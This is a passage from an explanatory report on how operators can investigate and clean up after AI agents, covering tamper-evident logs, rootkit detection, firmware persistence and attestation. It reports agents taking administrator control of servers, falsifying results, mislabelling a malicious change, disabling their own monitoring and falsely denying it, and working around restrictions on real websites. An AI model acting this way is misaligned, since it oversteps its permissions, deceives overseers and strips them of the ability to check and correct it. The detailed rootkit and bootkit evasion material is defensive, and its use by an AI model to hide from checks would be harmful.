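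The claim about monitors is harder to assess, because OpenAI does not say in its statement which logs the monitors read. If they read the same transcripts as METR, they would have seen the same false results. They might still have caught the deception, since the agents discussed it openly in their written reasoning. But someone compiling a clean-up list should give more weight to METR's finding, because a false entry can hide a change whether or not a grader reads it.

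### How a hash chain reveals later changes

Anyone with full control of the machine that stores an ordinary log can edit the log. Agents had gained administrator rights over the cluster that hosted the message board by the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. METR therefore could not rule out that they had altered the messages, though it thinks this unlikely.

A tamper-evident log does not prevent such edits, but it lets an investigator detect them. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described an early design in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998). It uses a hash chain. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short fingerprint, like the digests that Hugging Face used to check its packages. In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers both the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

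hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || entryᵢ)

The symbol || means writing one thing directly after the other. Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so it also depends on every earlier entry.

A toy version with small numbers shows the effect. Each log entry has a two-digit code. To get an entry's fingerprint, you write its code after the previous two-digit fingerprint, divide the resulting number by 97, and take the remainder. The starting fingerprint is 00. The first entry has the code 12, so its fingerprint is also 12. The second has the code 45, which gives 1245, and dividing by 97 leaves a fingerprint of 81. Suppose an agent later replaces the second entry, which records a new account, with one that records reading a file (code 21).

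| Entry | Code | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent logs in | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2. Agent creates an account (edited to "reads a file") | 45 (edited to 21) | 81 | 57 |
| 3. Agent edits a script | 30 | 79 | 07 |
| 4. Agent logs out | 13 | 56 | 34 |

If the agent edits only the entry, an investigator who recalculates the chain gets 57 where the log still contains 81. If the agent also replaces the later fingerprints, the recalculated chain matches the log. The investigator can then detect the edit only by comparing the last fingerprint, 34, with a copy of the original, 56, stored somewhere the agent could not write.

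The method therefore depends on the outside copy and how often the operator updates it. If the last fingerprint copied off the machine was the one for entry 1, the agent could rewrite entries 2 to 4 and that fingerprint would still match. A fingerprint also shows only that something changed, so to be able to recover the original text, the operator needs to send each entry to a separate log server as it is written.

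Real logs use much stronger functions than division by 97, such as SHA-256, for which nobody has published a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. Schneier and Kelsey add a secret key, which the machine shares with a trusted computer and uses to authenticate each entry. After every entry, the machine replaces the key with the key's hash and erases the old key. An intruder who takes over the machine finds only the current key and cannot recover the earlier ones needed to forge earlier entries. The intruder can still add false new entries that look authentic.

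### Merkle trees for large logs

To check one old entry in a hash chain, an investigator has to recalculate the chain from that entry to the latest trusted fingerprint. This is slow when the log has millions of entries. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, used a form of Merkle tree instead. A Merkle tree starts with one fingerprint for each entry and combines them in pairs until only one, the root, remains. With four entries whose fingerprints are L₁ to L₄, the calculation is:

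N₁₂ = H(L₁ || L₂)

N₃₄ = H(L₃ || L₄)

R₄ = H(N₁₂ || N₃₄)

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. Suppose an investigator has a trusted copy of the root, R₄, and wants to check entry 2. The log server supplies L₁ and N₃₄. The investigator calculates L₂ from the entry and combines it with L₁ to get N₁₂, then combines N₁₂ with N₃₄ and compares the result with R₄. If someone has changed the entry, the result will not match R₄.

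The number of fingerprints in the proof grows with the logarithm of the log's length, so a proof for a log of Hugging Face's 17,613 actions would need at most 15. Crosby and Wallach compared their tree with a hash chain on a log of 80 million events. Proving that one event was present took about 3 kilobytes of data with the tree, but might take 800 megabytes with a hash chain.

A consistency proof shows that a longer version of the log still contains all the old entries, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the log grows from four entries to six. The server supplies N₅₆, the combined fingerprint of the two new entries, and the investigator checks that H(R₄ || N₅₆) equals the new root, R₆. If someone has altered or removed any of the first four entries, the server cannot produce a value that makes the check succeed. The same method works for logs of other lengths, though it may need a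 few more fingerprints.

Investigators could have settled METR's doubt about the message board if the package server had recorded every upload in a Merkle-tree log and OpenAI had stored the root somewhere else each day. They could then have checked whether agents had changed any of the older records on 19 July.

### What an intact log can miss

A log can pass all these checks and still be incomplete or false. METR estimates that restarts erased 3 to 4 per cent of the agents' activity after they had found the board. A hash chain built from the remaining entries would still verify. It would also verify with the falsified results in METR's transcripts, because those results were already false when the system recorded them.

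The best way to detect falsified logs is to compare them with a second record that the agent would have had to falsify separately. If a transcript contains only a harmless command but the server at the other end logged a new account at the same moment, investigators know where to look. The second record should come from a machine the agent never controlled. Missing entries are also easier to notice if each program writes a short entry at fixed intervals, even when nothing is happening.

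When agents share a login, as OpenAI's agents did for the package server, a log entry under that login does not identify which agent was responsible. The names on the message board were not reliable either, as one agent accidentally posted under another's name. METR could eventually trace almost any message to its author, but only because it also had the transcripts.

### The agent's own account

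An operator can also ask the agent what it did. The answer may save days of searching, but staff should treat it as a source of leads and check it against the records.

On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said this could be a "benign" form of over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. The false denial is especially troublesome because the agent had weakened one of the sources staff would normally use to check its denial.

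Agents also describe their work as they go, and these descriptions can be just as misleading. METR found that the agent behind the malicious change to Hugging Face's code had labelled it "isolated diagnostics". An honest agent can also be wrong. One agent found messages it did not remember sending, because a restart had erased that part of its memory.

Agents were more candid in the reasoning they wrote down while they worked. They planned their deceptions openly there, and METR searched for signs that they had tried to manipulate the reasoning but found none. Investigators should read this reasoning where they have it, although another model might be less candid.

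Even a truthful record is of little use if nobody reads it in time. Anthropic's October 2026 review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, found that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

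In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". After a delay that long, an operator who deletes logs after 30 days would have none left to reconstruct what the agent did, and the last backup from before the agent's change might also be gone.

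## Searching a running system, and why a clean scan is not proof

Staff can use logs to decide where to look, but they can find unlogged changes only by searching the machines themselves. The quickest method is to run a scanner on each live machine, but the scanner depends on the operating system it is meant to check.

### How a rootkit falsifies a scan

Most scanners request lists of files, running programs and open network connections from the operating system rather than reading the disk or memory directly. Each request passes down through several layers of software, and the answer returns through the same layers. The most privileged layer is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the memory, the disks and every other program.

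A rootkit inserts itself into one of the layers between the program requesting a file listing and the disk. When a scanner requests the contents of a folder, the rootkit lets the request through, removes its own files from the results and passes on the rest. Wang, Beck and colleagues (2005), in *Detecting Stealth Software with Strider GhostBuster*, examined ten Windows programs that hid files and found six techniques, which worked at several of these layers.

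The simplest rootkits replace the tools that list files and programs. An administrator can expose these by running clean copies of the tools from a read-only disc. This stops working once an intruder has changed the kernel, because the clean tools then receive the same false information as the altered ones. How far a scan can be trusted therefore depends on which privileges the agent obtained. An agent confined to an ordinary user account cannot normally alter the kernel, but in July 2026 agents took full control of the machine underneath OpenAI's package server. After that, no tool running on that machine could be relied on to find everything.

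### Cohen's proof that no detector is perfect

Detection would have limits even if every answer from the operating system were accurate. The best-known limit, which Fred Cohen proved in the 1980s, is that no program can correctly decide for every possible program whether it is a virus. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that infects other programs by altering them to include a copy of itself, possibly in a changed form.

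Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proves this by contradiction. Suppose someone has written a perfect detector, D. Now write a program, CV, that runs D on CV's own code and then does the opposite of what D predicts:

- If D reports that CV is a virus, CV infects nothing, so it is not a virus.
- If D reports that CV is not a virus, CV infects another program, so it is a virus.

D is wrong in both cases, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

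Most of what an agent might leave behind, such as an extra account or a backdoor, need not copy itself and so is not a virus in Cohen's sense, but the same limit on detection applies. Evans (2017) derives this limit in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* from Alan Turing's proof that no program can always determine whether another program will eventually stop, and points out that similar arguments cover almost any interesting program behaviour.

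Evans notes that this result does not rule out a detector that is right nearly all the time. It also does not rule out one that never misses a virus, if the operator will accept false alarms; the extreme case is a "detector" that flags every program. Cohen observed that for any particular detection scheme there is a virus that can get around it, although any particular virus can be caught by some scheme. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) lists, alongside Cohen's result, a later one about viruses that keep rewriting themselves. For some of these viruses, no algorithm can recognise all their forms without error.

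The proof also applies only to judging what an unfamiliar program will do. It doesn't cover checking whether a file is identical to a known-good copy, which a computer can do perfectly by comparing the two. This is one reason Hugging Face's comparison of its packages with their expected digests was better evidence than a malware scan would have been. A rootkit could defeat even a perfect detector by giving it a clean file to examine.

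Cohen also noted that if the system keeps running during the clean-up, a program that staff have just cleaned can be infected again. Hugging Face found this when agents rebuilt their access faster than defenders could remove it. Precise removal requires precise detection. Without it, staff can still use an imprecise rule, such as Cohen's example of deleting every file written after a given date, but they lose any useful work done since.

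### Comparing two views of the same machine

Wang and colleagues, who worked mainly at Microsoft Research, treated hidden files as evidence of a rootkit. Their tool, GhostBuster, listed a machine's files twice, first through an ordinary request to Windows and then by reading the disk's master index of files directly, which bypassed the layers where most rootkits filter results. Any file that appeared only in the index was hidden, and legitimate programs rarely hide files.

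In tests on 12 real programs that hid files, settings, running programs or program components, the method detected all 12 without relying on details of how each one worked. On seven of the eight machines used for timing, the search for hidden files took between 30 seconds and 7 minutes. It raised no false alarms. The search for hidden programs took at most five seconds.

The rootkit FU hid programs by deleting their entries from the list Windows uses to report what is running. The programs kept running without those entries. GhostBuster's standard low-level scan read the same list, so its high-level and low-level views matched and it found nothing. It detected FU only in an advanced mode, which read a different record in the kernel. The low-level view has to come from somewhere the rootkit has not altered, and an investigator facing a new rootkit does not know where that is.

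A rootkit can also hide files from every program except the detector, or only from the tools administrators normally use. Wang and colleagues therefore ran GhostBuster's code inside other programs, including a commercial virus scanner. The scanner would then recognise the files of Hacker Defender, a common rootkit of the time, unless the rootkit hid them from it, in which case GhostBuster would detect the discrepancy.

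The security researcher Joanna Rutkowska (2005) objected, in a mailing-list post introducing an article, *Thoughts about Cross-View based Rootkit Detection*, that many people had begun to see comparing views as the ultimate way to find all rootkits and all compromises. Wang and colleagues did not claim this, and they list several things their tool would miss, including code in a computer's firmware or boot sectors and code injected into a program that was already running.

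For an operator checking up on an agent, the larger gap is that GhostBuster does not flag anything that is not hidden. *Strider GhostBuster* (2004), the first report on the tool, says, "The best way to hide is not trying to hide." The signing key that agents left in OpenAI's package cache was in a folder that anyone on the network could read. Both of GhostBuster's lists would have included the key, so comparing them would not have flagged it.

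Comparing the machine with an earlier, known-good snapshot would reveal such a file. But the comparison also reports every legitimate change since the snapshot, and Wang and colleagues warn that filtering these out takes extra work. There may be thousands of them if the agent's job was to make changes.

### Examining the disk from another system

A rootkit can falsify results only while it is running. Wang and colleagues therefore also started the suspect computer from a clean CD, read its disk from there, and compared the result with the list that the infected system had given earlier. Starting from the CD added only 1.5 to 3 minutes, but files that changed during the restart caused a few false alarms. Every machine had two or fewer, except one that had seven until the researchers switched off a background service.

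The method suits rented servers especially well because their disks are usually files or storage volumes that another machine can read. Wang and colleagues infected a virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs as software on a real one) with Hacker Defender, shut it down, and read its virtual disk from the host. The comparison exposed every hidden file and raised no false alarms, because both scans covered the same disk contents.

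Examining a machine from a clean system requires staff to trust that system, the hardware and firmware it runs on and, for a virtual machine, the host. Shutting a machine down erases whatever existed only in memory, so staff should copy the memory first. GhostBuster could make such a copy by deliberately crashing Windows. The researchers called the result an approximation of the truth, because a future rootkit might intercept the crash and remove itself from the copy.

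### Reading memory from a separate processor

*Copilot* (Petroni, Fraser and colleagues, 2004) checked a running server without relying on its suspect operating system. It used an add-in card that had its own processor and could read the server's memory without going through the kernel. When the kernel was believed to be clean, the card calculated fingerprints of its code and of some important tables, then recalculated them every 30 seconds. It reported any difference to a laptop over a separate cable, so that a compromised server could not block the warning.

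The card detected each of 12 Linux rootkits within 30 seconds of installation. Checking every 30 seconds reduced a test web server's throughput by 0.84 per cent, compared with 13.5 per cent for continuous checking. The detections are limited evidence about rootkits in general, because only six of the 12 were complete rootkits and 11 of the 12 got into the kernel by the same route. The other six each demonstrated a single function, such as hiding a program or recording keystrokes.

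Petroni and colleagues acknowledged that the card could miss some attacks. It could not read the processor's registers or cache, or pause the server. A rootkit might change the kernel and restore it between two checks, though checking at random intervals would make this harder. The list of running programs changes too quickly for the card to read it reliably, and some rootkits hide programs by editing that list. Someone also has to decide whether each reported change was an attack or ordinary maintenance.

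The main difficulty for an operator who first thinks of this after an incident is getting trustworthy starting fingerprints. If the agent had already changed the kernel, the card would record the altered version as correct and never report it. The card is useful only if staff installed it before the agent arrived, or if they have known-good fingerprints from elsewhere. The original installation disc is an imperfect source for these, because the kernel changes parts of itself as it starts.

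Later designs put the checker in different places. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Coprocessor-Based Introspection Framework Via Intel Management Engine*, run it on a small processor already built into many Intel systems. They argue that alternatives either require trust in a lot of other software or interrupt the operating system to share its processor time. Their approach needs no extra card, but the operator has to trust the built-in processor and its firmware.

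### The dispute over hidden hypervisors

A hypervisor is software that runs virtual machines and controls what each one sees of the hardware. An intruder who installed one beneath an existing operating system would control everything the system's own scanners could observe. In *SubVirt* (2006), King, Chen and colleagues built two working examples, one for Windows and one for Linux, to help defenders understand the threat. Their general rule was that whichever side controls the lower layer has the advantage.

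Their software needed administrator rights and changed what the computer loaded when it started. The original operating system then ran inside a virtual machine, and a user would notice few differences. A Linux computer that had started in 53 seconds took 74 seconds to restart. The Linux version could also fake a shutdown by putting the computer into a low-power sleep, so that a clean CD inserted afterwards would also run under the hypervisor's control. King and colleagues recommend unplugging the machine before starting it from a CD, and the same advice applies to any examination of a physical computer's disk.

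They considered their software hard but not impossible to detect from inside the virtual machine. It used processor time, memory and disk space, and an investigator could time a task with a wristwatch, which the hypervisor could not slow down.

Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues, some of whom worked for hypervisor makers, went further in *Compatibility is Not Transparency* (2007) and argued that a hypervisor can never pass for real hardware under close inspection. They showed that a hypervisor takes up space in a small cache that the processor uses to look up memory addresses, and that software inside the virtual machine can measure the loss. If the hypervisor fakes one clock, other clocks disagree with it. To keep them all consistent, it would have to simulate the hardware cycle by cycle, which slowed existing simulators by a factor of about 25,000. Even then, any network connection would provide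 an outside clock.

They concluded that an intruder has little reason to install a hypervisor ("Why bother?"), because doing so replaces a very hard question for the defender, whether someone has altered the operating system, with an easier one, whether a hypervisor is present. The evidence supports them on this narrower question, provided the hypervisor does not interfere with the detector. They assumed it would not, because interference requires knowing the detector in advance. King and colleagues had warned that a hypervisor could force a detector to report the wrong result, and an agent that had read the company's security code might know exactly which detector to expect.

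The argument is also weaker on rented servers, where a hypervisor is normally present, so finding one is little evidence of compromise. Garfinkel and colleagues correctly expected virtual machines to become common. King and colleagues thought that inserting a second hypervisor between the legitimate one and the operating system might even be easier than inserting one above real hardware.

On the other hand, as long as the agent never left its virtual machine, the cloud provider can read that machine's memory and disk from the hypervisor, which runs in the layer below. Both groups also agree that prevention is much easier than detection, since a small trusted hypervisor that was there first can block another from loading.

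No experiment clearly settled the public argument over whether hypervisor rootkits can be detected. *Virtualization Rootkit Wars*, a 2007 blog post, recounts how Polish researchers announced one called Blue Pill and described it as undetectable. American researchers challenged them to a detection contest, and the Polish team responded with a list of conditions.

### Linux rootkits in 2025 and 2026

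Most of these experiments are about 20 years old, and several used Windows XP. AI agents usually work on Linux servers, where rootkits have changed considerably. Elastic's *Hooked on Linux* traces their development from hijacked program libraries, through modules loaded into the kernel, to newer designs based on eBPF, a Linux feature that lets administrators load small programs into a running kernel. Security monitors also use eBPF, so finding eBPF programs is not suspicious in itself.

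Synacktiv, a French security company, found LinkPro, a rootkit of this kind, while responding to a break-in on Amazon's cloud in the summer of 2025. The intruders diverted payment requests, stole data and demanded a ransom, according to Synacktiv (2026). They entered through a vulnerable Jenkins server, which builds and tests software automatically. Coding agents often have access to such servers.

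Wiz's *eBPF rootkit targeting AWS and Linux environments* explains that one LinkPro component intercepts kernel requests that return a folder's contents and those that deal with eBPF programs, including requests to list them. An investigator who looks for such a rootkit by listing the machine's eBPF programs is therefore using a request that the rootkit intercepts.

Reading the disk from a clean system should reveal LinkPro's files, because the rootkit would not be running to hide them. But this might miss part of the intrusion, since Synacktiv's *LinkPro* reports that the same intruders also ran a backdoor called vShell in memory. To find both, staff would have to examine memory as well as the disk.

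This technique is no longer isolated. *Detection primitives for eBPF rootkits* (Susini and Muir, 2026), published in July by the monitoring company Datadog, reports that rootkits found in the wild evade a standard Linux tool for listing network connections that investigators had long considered hard to fool. They also evade tools that work only if intruders can't interfere with what the kernel reports about itself.

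VoidLink shows how little effort it now takes to produce such software. Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company, found samples in December 2025. Its first *VoidLink* report described highly skilled developers and a design that seemed intended for sale. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026), published on 20 January, revised that assessment and concluded that AI had written almost all of the software, probably under one person's direction. CTech's *The long-awaited era of sophisticated AI-generated malware has likely begun* reports that VoidLink was operational in under a week.

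Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink*, based on leaked source code, describes a framework of more than 30 plug-ins, with rootkit components that combine kernel modules and eBPF. Check Point's *VoidLink Signals the Start of a New Era in AI-Generated Malware* reported that, as of January, nobody had used VoidLink against victims.

A person directed the work on VoidLink, so it is not a case of an agent deciding to hide. But it does make it less safe to rely on the many scanners that look for files and traces seen in earlier attacks. If a model can write a new rootkit in days, an agent with similar skills could leave something that exists on only one company's machines, and these scanners would have no description of it. Methods that look for discrepancies or compare against known-good copies do not have this weakness.

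### Ivanti's integrity checker

Ivanti's Integrity Checker Tool is an instructive example of a commercial checker that failed. Ivanti's devices let employees connect to a company's network from outside, and in early 2024 intruders were exploiting several flaws in them. The tool looked for files that did not match the expected ones. It had an internal version, built into the device, and an external one.

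On 29 February, CISA's *Threat Actors Exploit Multiple Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure and Policy Secure* (2024) warned that intruders could deceive both the internal and external versions of Ivanti's integrity checker. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, issued the warning with agencies from several allied countries. In several investigations, devices had passed the check while compromised. The intruders had stolen passwords stored on the devices and installed web shells, small scripts that run commands sent over the web. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024), which published the same advisory, notes that in some cases the intruders then took over the organisation's entire system of user accounts.

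A clean scan does not prove that a device is clean. SC Media's *CISA warns of root persistence in hacked Ivanti devices* reports that the checker found no mismatched files on devices that contained web shells. Intruders had also overwritten files, changed their timestamps and reset part of the device's storage to make it look untouched.

CISA then tested the devices in its own laboratory and found that an intruder might keep full control even after a factory reset. This is worse than a missed detection, because a careful owner who was unsure about a scan would reset the device.

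Ivanti replied that it had updated the external checker to address the problems, and that remote attackers who tried CISA's persistence technique on a working device would lose their connection to it. The first claim has some support, since CyberScoop quotes CISA as saying that the "previous" external version had failed, and the agencies urged customers to run the new one, released two days before the warning. The second suggests that the technique is difficult to use remotely, but it does not show that the checker was reliable. A customer with a clean result from January still had to investigate again, because that result came from a version that intruders could deceive.

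### What a clean result is worth in numbers

Suppose staff think there is a 30 per cent chance that an agent left an implant on a server. They run a scan that detects 90 per cent of implants and gives no false alarms, and it finds nothing. Out of 100 servers with the same initial risk, on average 3 would have an implant that the scan missed and 70 would be clean, so the chance that an implant remains is 3 in 73, or about 4 per cent.

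A second scan might reduce this a great deal or not at all, depending on why the first one missed what it missed.

| Scans, all with a clean result | Calculation | Chance that an implant remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% |
| One scan | 0.03 / 0.73 | 4.1% |
| Two scans that miss implants independently | 0.003 / 0.703 | 0.4% |
| Two scans that share half of their blind spot | 0.0165 / 0.7165 | 2.3% |
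| Two scans with the same blind spot | 0.03 / 0.73 | 4.1% |

In the fourth row, the second scan cannot find half of the implants that the first scan missed, and it finds 90 per cent of the other half.

If two products from different companies both get their information from the kernel, a rootkit there can feed false results to both. Scanning the running system and examining its disk from a clean machine are much closer to independent checks, because a rootkit that falsifies the scan can't affect the disk examination. However, neither check is likely to flag a valid-looking administrator account or a copied key, and both may miss a firmware implant.

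The 90 per cent detection rate is an assumption, and published tests do not support a much better one. GhostBuster and Copilot each detected 12 out of 12 rootkits, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be as low as 78 per cent. At that rate, one clean scan would leave an almost 9 per cent chance that an implant remains. This figure also assumes that the agent's implant resembles rootkits from two decades ago, which the researchers already had when they ran their tests.

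The starting estimate matters just as much. If the agent only ever had a restricted account and staff put the chance of an implant at 5 per cent, a clean result from the same scan lowers it to about 0.5 per cent. If records show that the agent controlled the kernel and staff put the chance at 80 per cent, a clean result lowers it only to about 29 per cent. The true figure would be higher, because the scan is least reliable when the agent has controlled the kernel. On such a server, staff should use a scan to find out what happened, then rebuild the machine whatever the result.

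## Firmware, boot and attestation

Rebuilding a server usually means erasing its disk and installing a clean operating system. This leaves the firmware unchanged, because firmware is stored in chips on the motherboard and in individual components, where the installer does not write.

Changing firmware normally takes administrator rights on a physical machine, so an agent that never left its virtual machine is unlikely to have done it. Agents at OpenAI had deeper access once they controlled the machine that the package server ran on. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face has reported altered firmware, but a fresh disk image does not rule it out after access like that.

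### What runs below the operating system

When a server starts, its boot firmware runs first. On most modern machines, this firmware follows the UEFI standard. It prepares the hardware and starts a boot loader, a small program on the disk, which starts the kernel. Each stage controls the next, so altered boot firmware can tamper with a newly installed kernel every time the machine starts.

Many servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate processor that lets staff manage the machine remotely. According to Cloudflare, which runs a large server network, the controller can update the boot firmware and turn the server off and on, and malware on the controller could persist on the server.

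Disks and network cards run their own firmware. In 2015 the security company Kaspersky reported that a group it called Equation could reprogram hard disks from more than a dozen brands. This undermines the usual clean-up of erasing the disk, because the disk's own firmware carries out the erase command and reports the result.

### LoJax and BlackLotus

In *LoJax* (2018), the security company ESET reports finding the first known UEFI rootkit on a victim's computer. A hacking group called Sednit had written a malicious module into the chip that holds the boot firmware. The module put the group's malware back on the Windows disk and made sure it ran at startup. Reinstalling Windows or replacing the disk did not remove the module, so the owner had to overwrite the chip with a clean image made for that motherboard, or replace the motherboard.

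ESET confirmed only one successful installation in a firmware chip. Sednit's tool could write to the chip only if its write protections were vulnerable or misconfigured, so current, properly configured firmware reduced the risk. ESET's researchers also found a couple of systems that had LoJax software but none of Sednit's usual tools. They presumed that LoJax was a backup in case the group lost its other access.

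BlackLotus, which criminals sold for $5,000, used an easier method. It bypassed Secure Boot, a UEFI feature that makes the firmware refuse boot files without an accepted signature. BlackLotus brought its own copies of old boot files that had valid signatures and a known flaw (ESET, 2023). Microsoft had fixed the flaw in January 2022, but nobody had added the old files to the list of files that firmware must reject, so a fully updated Windows 11 computer would still run them.

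The BlackLotus bootkit sits on a small disk partition that holds boot files. Erasing the whole disk removes it, but reinstalling Windows on the main partition may not. The Hacker News' *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (2026) reports that both BlackLotus and a newer version, BlackX, also add a key of their own to those the computer accepts for boot files. These keys are in the motherboard's memory rather than on the disk, so staff have to check the list of accepted keys as well as the disk.

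Intruders used BlackX, which relied on the same 2022 flaw, against diplomatic organisations in Central Asia in early 2026. To block the old files, administrators have to ban a Microsoft certificate by hand, and many had not done so. The certificate expired on 19 October 2026, but expiry does not stop the files from loading.

Many Linux servers start with a small Microsoft-signed boot loader called a shim. ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026) identified 11 vulnerable shims that let attackers bypass Secure Boot. An operator who finds Secure Boot switched on after an incident therefore knows fairly little about what the machine has been running.

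### Management controllers on rented servers

Cloud companies rent out bare-metal servers, which are physical machines that only one customer uses at a time. When a customer leaves, the provider rents the same hardware to someone else. Eclypsium's *The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (2019) warns that a server could pass through dozens of customers, each with direct control of the hardware.

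Eclypsium, a firmware security company, rented a server from IBM for an experiment it called Cloudborne. Its researchers made a harmless change to the firmware of the server's management controller and added a user account to the controller. They returned the server and later rented the same one again. IBM had removed the account but left the altered firmware in place.

According to SC Media, IBM rated the problem as low severity and found no sign that anyone had exploited it. IBM nevertheless said it would overwrite all controllers with factory firmware between customers, even those that reported current firmware, and would also erase their logs and replace their passwords (The Register, 2019). Eclypsium said it still had access on the morning of 26 February, despite the reported change, so the new process may not yet have reached every server.

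IBM was right not to rely on the firmware version that a controller reported. In 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described iLOBleed, a rootkit in the management controllers of HPE servers that blocked firmware updates while making them appear to succeed. Staff who suspect a controller is compromised should use separate equipment to write clean firmware directly to its chip. They should copy the logs before erasing them.

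### The Cisco firewalls of 2025 and 2026

Two implants on Cisco firewalls show how a fix for one kind of persistence can miss another. The first became public in September 2025. *RayInitiator & LINE VIPER* (2025), a report by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a bootkit (malware that runs as the device starts) that survived restarts and firmware upgrades on older ASA 5500-X models. These models had no Secure Boot, so they did not check the signatures of their early boot software.

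Cisco (2025) released software that checked the boot firmware of the affected models and removed the bootkit if present. In November the company still had not seen persistence on models with Secure Boot. It assessed with high confidence that upgrading would break the intruders' attack chain.

In April 2026, CISA (2026) and the NCSC published an analysis of FIRESTARTER, a backdoor on newer Cisco firewalls that support Secure Boot. Intruders had installed it on a US government agency's firewall before 25 September 2025. The Record (2026), a cybersecurity news site, reports that the intruders used it to return in March 2026 without exploiting the original flaws again. The September updates closed those flaws but did not remove a backdoor that was already installed. Cisco's November statement described only what the company had observed, and owners of newer models could easily have read it as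 a reason not to check for a backdoor.

An ordinary restart does not remove FIRESTARTER. Cisco (2026) says disconnecting the power does, but recommends reinstalling the device's software, partly because a sudden power cut can damage the disk. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, required providers to unplug affected devices by 29 April, and listed collecting logs and looking for signs of compromise as earlier steps. CISA told agencies not to unplug devices until it directed them to, which makes sense if investigators still need the contents of memory.

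Cisco's test for the backdoor checks for a process with a particular name, but Cisco warns that another version of the backdoor might use a different name. Reinstallation is safer because it does not depend on knowing the process's name.

### An attack on the reinstallation process

Staff who reinstall many servers at once often have them load the new operating system over the network. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) describes a serious flaw in the network boot code of EDK II, the open-source project on which most manufacturers base their UEFI firmware. An attacker who can reach a machine while it boots over the network can run code on it without a password, before the operating system loads. In Google's laboratory, a machine attacked this way started an unsigned operating system even though Secure Boot was on.

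The attack works only during a short window, and the attacker has to know which firmware build the machine uses, or the machine will crash. But an agent that still controls one computer on the network could be in position to attack the others just as staff reinstall them. Staff can avoid this by reinstalling from local media or on a separate network that contains only machines they trust.

AI models at Google and Anthropic found the flaw independently. Anthropic's model needed only the source code to find it, and wrote a fix. An agent with similar ability might find firmware flaws too, so operators should not assume that only governments can reach this layer. The maintainers published their advisory on 22 October, but manufacturers were still releasing the corrected firmware one product at a time at the start of December.

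### Measured boot, step by step

Secure Boot decides whether a file may run. Measured boot keeps a record of what ran, which another computer can check. The record goes into a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). It has registers, known as PCRs, that software cannot set to a value of its choice. Software can only add a measurement, and the chip then calculates the new value:

PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)

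This is the same calculation as in a hash chain for logs. The process goes as follows:

1. The machine restarts and the register returns to zero.
2. A small piece of startup code hashes the boot firmware and sends the hash to the chip, then runs the firmware.
3. The firmware does the same for the boot loader, and the boot loader does the same for the kernel.
4. A separate computer, the verifier, sends the machine a nonce, a random number it has never used before.
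5. The chip signs the register's value together with the nonce, using a key that does not leave the chip.
6. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the value with a reference value from a known-good machine.

In remote attestation, a nonce stops a compromised machine from reusing a report it saved while it was still clean.

Suppose each component has a two-digit measurement. The toy hash function is again the remainder after division by 97. In the table, an agent has changed only the boot loader.

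| Stage | Clean measurement | Clean register | Measurement after the change | Register after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | – | 00 | – | 00 |
| 1. Boot firmware | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| 2. Boot loader | 52 | 48 | 58 | 54 |
| 3. Kernel | 17 | 64 | 17 | 82 |

The expected value is 64, but the verifier receives 82. To find out which component changed, it also requests the machine's list of measurements. The list shows 58 for the boot loader, where the reference list has 52. If the altered boot loader edits the list to show 52, the verifier recalculates the register from the list and gets 64, which does not match the signed 82.

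The boot loader cannot hide its own measurement, because the firmware recorded it before the boot loader ran. It could still send a false measurement for the kernel. In this toy version, sending 96 would bring the register back to the expected 64. With the hash functions in real chips, finding such a value is impractical.

### What a correct attestation report proves

A correct report is good evidence that the machine loaded the expected components when it last started. It can reveal attacks that Secure Boot allows. For example, BlackLotus used an old boot file with a valid signature, which a verifier that accepted only the current file would detect. This check is much weaker if the operator's reference list includes every version Microsoft ever signed. The US National Security Agency's *BlackLotus Mitigation Guide* (2023) recommends monitoring these measurements and the contents of the boot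 partition.

Approved software may have flaws. A machine with the network-boot flaw would still report the firmware its manufacturer intended. If an attacker then took over the running firmware, the verifier could no longer rely on later measurements, because the compromised firmware would be taking them.

An attestation report covers only what the machine measured. If an agent breaks in after startup, the measurements taken at boot do not change. Linux can also measure programs before they run, but this does not reveal code that an intruder injects into a program already in memory. The report may omit the firmware of disks, network cards and the management controller.

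Attestation is reliable only if nobody has tampered with the startup code that takes the first measurement. In *BIOS Chronomancy* (2013), Butterworth, Kallenberg and colleagues changed 51 bytes of this code on a Dell laptop and made the TPM report the firmware as unaltered. They also built a version that survived an attempt to overwrite it with a clean image. Many newer machines begin with a check built into the processor, which makes this harder. Attestation also depends on the TPM's signing key staying secret. In *TPM-FAIL* (2019), Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues showed that they could recover signing keys from Intel's firmware-based TPM in 4 to 20 minutes by timing its operations.

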